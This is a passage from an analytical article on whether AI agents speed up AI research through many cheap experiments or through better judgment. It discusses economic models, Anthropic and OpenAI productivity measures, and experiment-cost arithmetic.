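- If AI has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the return is about 4%.
- The average may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, the return over those points would be 19%.

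In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* takes a similar view of the present, that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Cunningham is also an author of the apple-picking model and the speedrun study, so their agreement with this one is not independent confirmation.

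The calculation can't separate search from informed choice, because a 15% rise in productivity could come from running more experiments or from choosing better ones. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of taste as a possible bottleneck but leave modeling it to future work.

Their analysis suggests that search would speed progress first in work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect AI to help most there and least where checking takes many resources, such as changing a model's architecture. This uneven help can produce a burst of progress that later fades. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing power and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double.

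Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about overcoming such limits. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough. But the simulation starts with software research fully automated, so it doesn't show whether agents can reach that point without better taste.

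### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research.

| Measure | Figures | Can it separate search from informed choice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | No |
| Anthropic: model's next step judged better than the researcher's | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Partly |
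| Anthropic: researchers' estimate of their output with AI | 4 times as much in March 2026 | No |
| OpenAI: successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person intervened | More than half, over six months | No |
| OpenAI: agents' working time per day of human work | 3.1 days in August 2026 | No |

In the first test, Claude rewrites the program, runs it, times it and repeats. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it doesn't carry over to real training. Newer models may write better versions or try more of them. The article doesn't give the number of versions or the gain from a typical one. A graph of the speed-up against the number of versions timed would help distinguish these explanations, because a large gain from the first version can't come from selection.

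The next-step test comes closer to measuring informed choice, because the model makes one suggestion and can't test it. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed the model only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the first model or the researcher had the better idea. The result still reflects both prior knowledge and use of the session's evidence, and nobody tested the suggestions.

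The choice of moments also favours the model. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these two rates would win about 42% of the time overall. Cunningham and colleagues list the 64% among the best evidence for an acceleration but don't mention how Anthropic selected the moments.

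OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. This is a claim about execution, since people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

The rate of intervention shows that the agents needed help, but not what kind. A person may have corrected a poor choice of experiment, supplied a missing password or approved the next step. The rate also covers only the tasks that succeeded. OpenAI could learn more by recording what each intervention changed and by letting a random sample of tasks continue without intervention. If the agents chose worse experiments in that sample, people's interventions had been improving those choices.

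OpenAI also reports that very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. This is only weak evidence that agents make few important decisions, because an agent can abandon a project in one sentence. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, which would fit faster search, but the available computing power had also grown.

The company next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Building it would require either good judgment about what to try or enough experiments to make up for lacking that judgment.

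### Can many cheap experiments replace taste?

The pace of progress from search or informed choice depends partly on what an experiment costs. Suppose an agent succeeds with 1 experiment in 200, while a researcher with good taste succeeds with 1 in 20 but also needs $2,500 of working time per success. If an experiment costs $5, a success costs $1,000 with the agent and $2,600 with the researcher. If an experiment costs $10,000, a success costs $2 million with the agent and about $200,000 with the researcher. The costs are equal at about $14 per experiment, leaving aside the cost of running the agent's own model.

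Anthropic argues that experiments can replace much of research taste. It points out that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. Anthropic concludes that progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast. Even if Claude never develops good taste, the company expects progress to keep accelerating, because each researcher can direct far more work.

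AI systems have already produced useful improvements on problems where testing an idea takes few resources. Cunningham and Shetty cite Google's report that AlphaEvolve made an important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power through better scheduling. Anthropic's agents closed 97% of a performance gap in a safety problem, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

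Human taste also involves a lot of trial and error. The speedrun contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If people succeed mainly because more of their guesses are right, an agent that guesses right less often can catch up by making more guesses.

However, one of the same contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, while METR's agents used far more computing per success and found less. Marcus objects in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that human-level AI will require new ideas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

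Anthropic's argument also has a gap, since progress in small steps may still need good judgement when people choose which of many possible steps to try. The company acknowledges that larger training runs may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, though it considers this unlikely. It suggests that this judgement may be another skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny.

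Small experiments can also select the wrong ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the initial training of language models have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some of the most valuable changes may therefore show little benefit in a small experiment. Other results do carry over to larger models. Muon, for example, came from the speedrun, and several developers now use it to train very large models. A laboratory needs to know how often small results carry over before it can rely on thousands of small tests.

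AI as Normal Technology calls agents' poor performance at open-ended research an unresolved bottleneck but leaves open whether self-improvement requires them to get better at it. Making existing methods more efficient might be enough for a long time. The article also points out that people failed to foresee earlier bottlenecks, such as the need for good training environments for reinforcement learning.

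### When computing power holds back good choices

Better taste reduces the number of experiments a laboratory needs, but the remaining ones still take time and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments used the rest. If choosing directions takes 5% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes 40%, making everything else instant would make the project only 2.2 times as fast.

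Waiting for experimental results also delays any compounding, because even a model that chooses experiments brilliantly can't use the results to help train its successor until they arrive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay as the time between an improvement in AI capability and the resulting increase in research productivity.

Suppose one system's average edit gains 3 points, but it can test only one edit a week because each test needs a large training run. Another system's average edit gains nothing, but it can test ten edits a day and keep the best. If the effects of its edits have a standard deviation of 2 points, the second system gains about 3.1 points a day, or about 22 a week, for as long as easy improvements last. If both systems could test only one edit a week, the first would still gain 3 points a week, while the second would gain only 0.8 by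 rejecting harmful edits.
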